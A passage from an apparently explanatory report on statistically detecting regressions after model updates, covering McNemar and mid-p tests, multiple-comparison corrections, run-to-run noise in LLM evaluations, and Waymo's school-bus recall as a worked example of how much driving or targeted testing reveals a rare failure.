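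Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show that the balance between broken and fixed answers matters more than the total number changed. The model was tested on 25,282 questions, then tested again, without retraining, in versions that store some numbers less precisely. One version broke about 1,240 answers and fixed about 1,040. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but an equally good model would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of showing such an imbalance. Another version broke about 1,100 answers and fixed about as many, so it showed no sign of a decline.

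McNemar's test, run on the whole test set, can't detect a loss in one group of cases if gains elsewhere outweigh it. In the example from the start of this report, the update broke 300 cases and fixed 500, so the test would show a clear improvement. If the test is run on only the 50 night-time school buses, where the update broke 20 cases and fixed none, it gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

### False alarms across many slices

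If a harmless update had a 5% chance of failing the test on each slice, a team with 200 slices would get ten false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 200 = 0.00025

If an update breaks 12 cases and fixes none, p is 0.00049, which is too high. With 13 broken and none fixed, p is 0.00024, which is low enough. The correction therefore raises the requirement from 6 broken cases to 13. A slice with only 12 cases could never fail the check, even if the update broke all of them.

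This makes real losses much easier to miss. The table shows the chance of detecting an update that breaks each case in a slice with 10% probability, independently of the others, and fixes none.

| Cases in the slice | Detected if 6 broken cases are enough | Detected if it takes 13 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 94% | 20% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The exact test is also stricter than necessary. With six changed cases, for example, its false-alarm rate is 3.1%, below the 5% allowed. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Under mid-p, five broken cases and none fixed give a p-value of 0.031.

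Another option is to test in two rounds. The team flags every slice with p below 0.05, collects fresh cases for those slices only, and tests again. With ten flagged slices, the corrected threshold is 0.005, and nine broken cases are enough. The second round needs fresh cases because the team picked these slices for their bad results, some of which were due to chance.

Kübler and colleagues propose a test based on the largest drop in any one task. It simulates how large that drop would be if nothing had changed. The test works best when an update harms a single task, while pooling all the cases works best when the harm is spread out, so pooling is the wrong choice for a rare behaviour.

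The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false alarm may take engineers a few days to investigate, while a missed loss may leave a child in the path of a moving car. For school buses, it makes sense to review every broken case rather than wait until there are six. If a case fails each time the team runs it, the failure is real, and the team needs statistics only to judge how far it extends beyond that case.

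### Answers that change from run to run

When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong, even though the model was set to always choose the most probable token. Rounding errors were enough to cause this. Kaplan recommends measuring this noise first by comparing two sets of answers from an unchanged model.

If the old and new versions each pass a certain kind of case 90% of the time, the chance that the old one passes and the new one fails in a single run is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A hundred such cases would produce about nine apparent regressions and nine apparent repairs, even with no real change. The paired test allows for this because regressions and repairs balance out on average, but a real loss of three or four cases would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

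Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Two models' average scores must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Comparing their answers problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends repeated runs, but advises against changing a model's randomness setting just to reduce noise. A team that changed it would be testing a setting its customers may not use.

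McNemar's test works on results that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply directly to the averages. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences produced by randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new".

Testing a safeguard may take many runs. If a model gives in to a particular harmful request 2% of the time, one run will probably miss it, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs test the model only on that request. Ten runs of each of 30 requests are not 300 independent tests, because results from the same request are related, as are results from six wordings of one question.

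More runs also don't help if the test uses the wrong setting. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful answered his test questions much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour also did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. Kaplan caused the decline on purpose, and he retrained the models without changing their inputs.

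### How many miles to see one school-bus failure

Waymo's school-bus recall offers a way to estimate how much ordinary driving it would have taken to reveal a real regression. The company's filing with NHTSA lists 12 related citations over 50 days, from 25 September to 14 November 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about 2 million miles a week.

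miles driven = 50 / 7 × 2 million = 14.3 million

rate = 12 / 14.3 = 0.84 citations per million miles

If such events happen at random at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of seeing none in m million miles is e^(−rm). Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three again:

m = 3 / r = 3 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6 million miles

The whole fleet drove that far in less than two weeks. Twenty test cars each driving 1,000 miles a week would need almost three and a half years, and so would a staged release to 1% of the fleet.

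The estimate is rough, partly because citations undercount events. The first known failure didn't lead to a citation, and the 19 incidents in Austin alone outnumber the 12 citations, though they may not all have had the same cause. The mileage is also uncertain. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts Waymo's driverless total at 127 million miles through September 2025, and Waymo puts it at 170.7 million through December. The difference works out to about 3.3 million miles a week.

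| Assumption | Events per million miles | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 events, 2 million miles a week | 0.84 | 3.6 million |
| 12 events, 3.3 million miles a week | 0.50 | 5.9 million |
| 24 events, 2 million miles a week | 1.68 | 1.8 million |

Twelve is also a small count, so chance alone would leave a 95% range of about 2 to 7 million miles even if the count and mileage were exactly right. Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November, so some of the miles in the calculation were on corrected software, and the faulty software's true rate was probably higher. But the 50 days start and end with a citation, which makes the rate look higher than it would over a period chosen in advance. The calculation also treats all miles alike, although a car driving at night or in the summer holidays meets few school buses.

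One event would not have proved a regression either. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in such events, which implies that earlier software sometimes passed stopped buses too. A team would need enough events from both versions to show that the rate had risen.

The same arithmetic applies to the period since the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. At its average pace for the first half of the year, Waymo drove about 46 million miles from April to June, which gives an upper bound of 0.065 citations per million miles, about an eighth of the 0.50 in the table. This is good evidence that citations became rarer, but weaker evidence that the cars' behaviour improved, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

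### Tests aimed at school buses

Most of those miles contain no stopped school bus, so a team can skip nearly all of them by testing only encounters with buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying in January 2026 that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If the number in autumn 2025 was 3,000 a week, the 12 citations came from about 21,400 encounters, or one in 1,800. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would then take about 5,400 encounters. At 30 seconds each, that is 45 hours of simulated driving, compared with 180,000 hours to drive 3.6 million miles at 20 mph.

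A narrower test needs even fewer runs. The fault appeared only when the car's software classified the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. If engineers built scenes that made this classification more likely, and the car failed in one of every ten, 29 runs would be enough. However, they would need to suspect the right feature before seeing it fail.

Thousands of school-bus scenes also don't test how the model handles fire engines, level crossings or anything else left out of the set. Randomly sampled driving scenes are a far less efficient way to detect a particular loss, but they can include anything that appears on the roads.

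Even a team that thinks to test for school buses can leave part of the system out of its tests. Waymo validated its fix before installing it, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the company said the fix was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The agency opened that review in November 2026 and has not yet determined the causes.

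On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the car alone could miss this failure, however many runs it included, if the simulator always supplied the correct answer.
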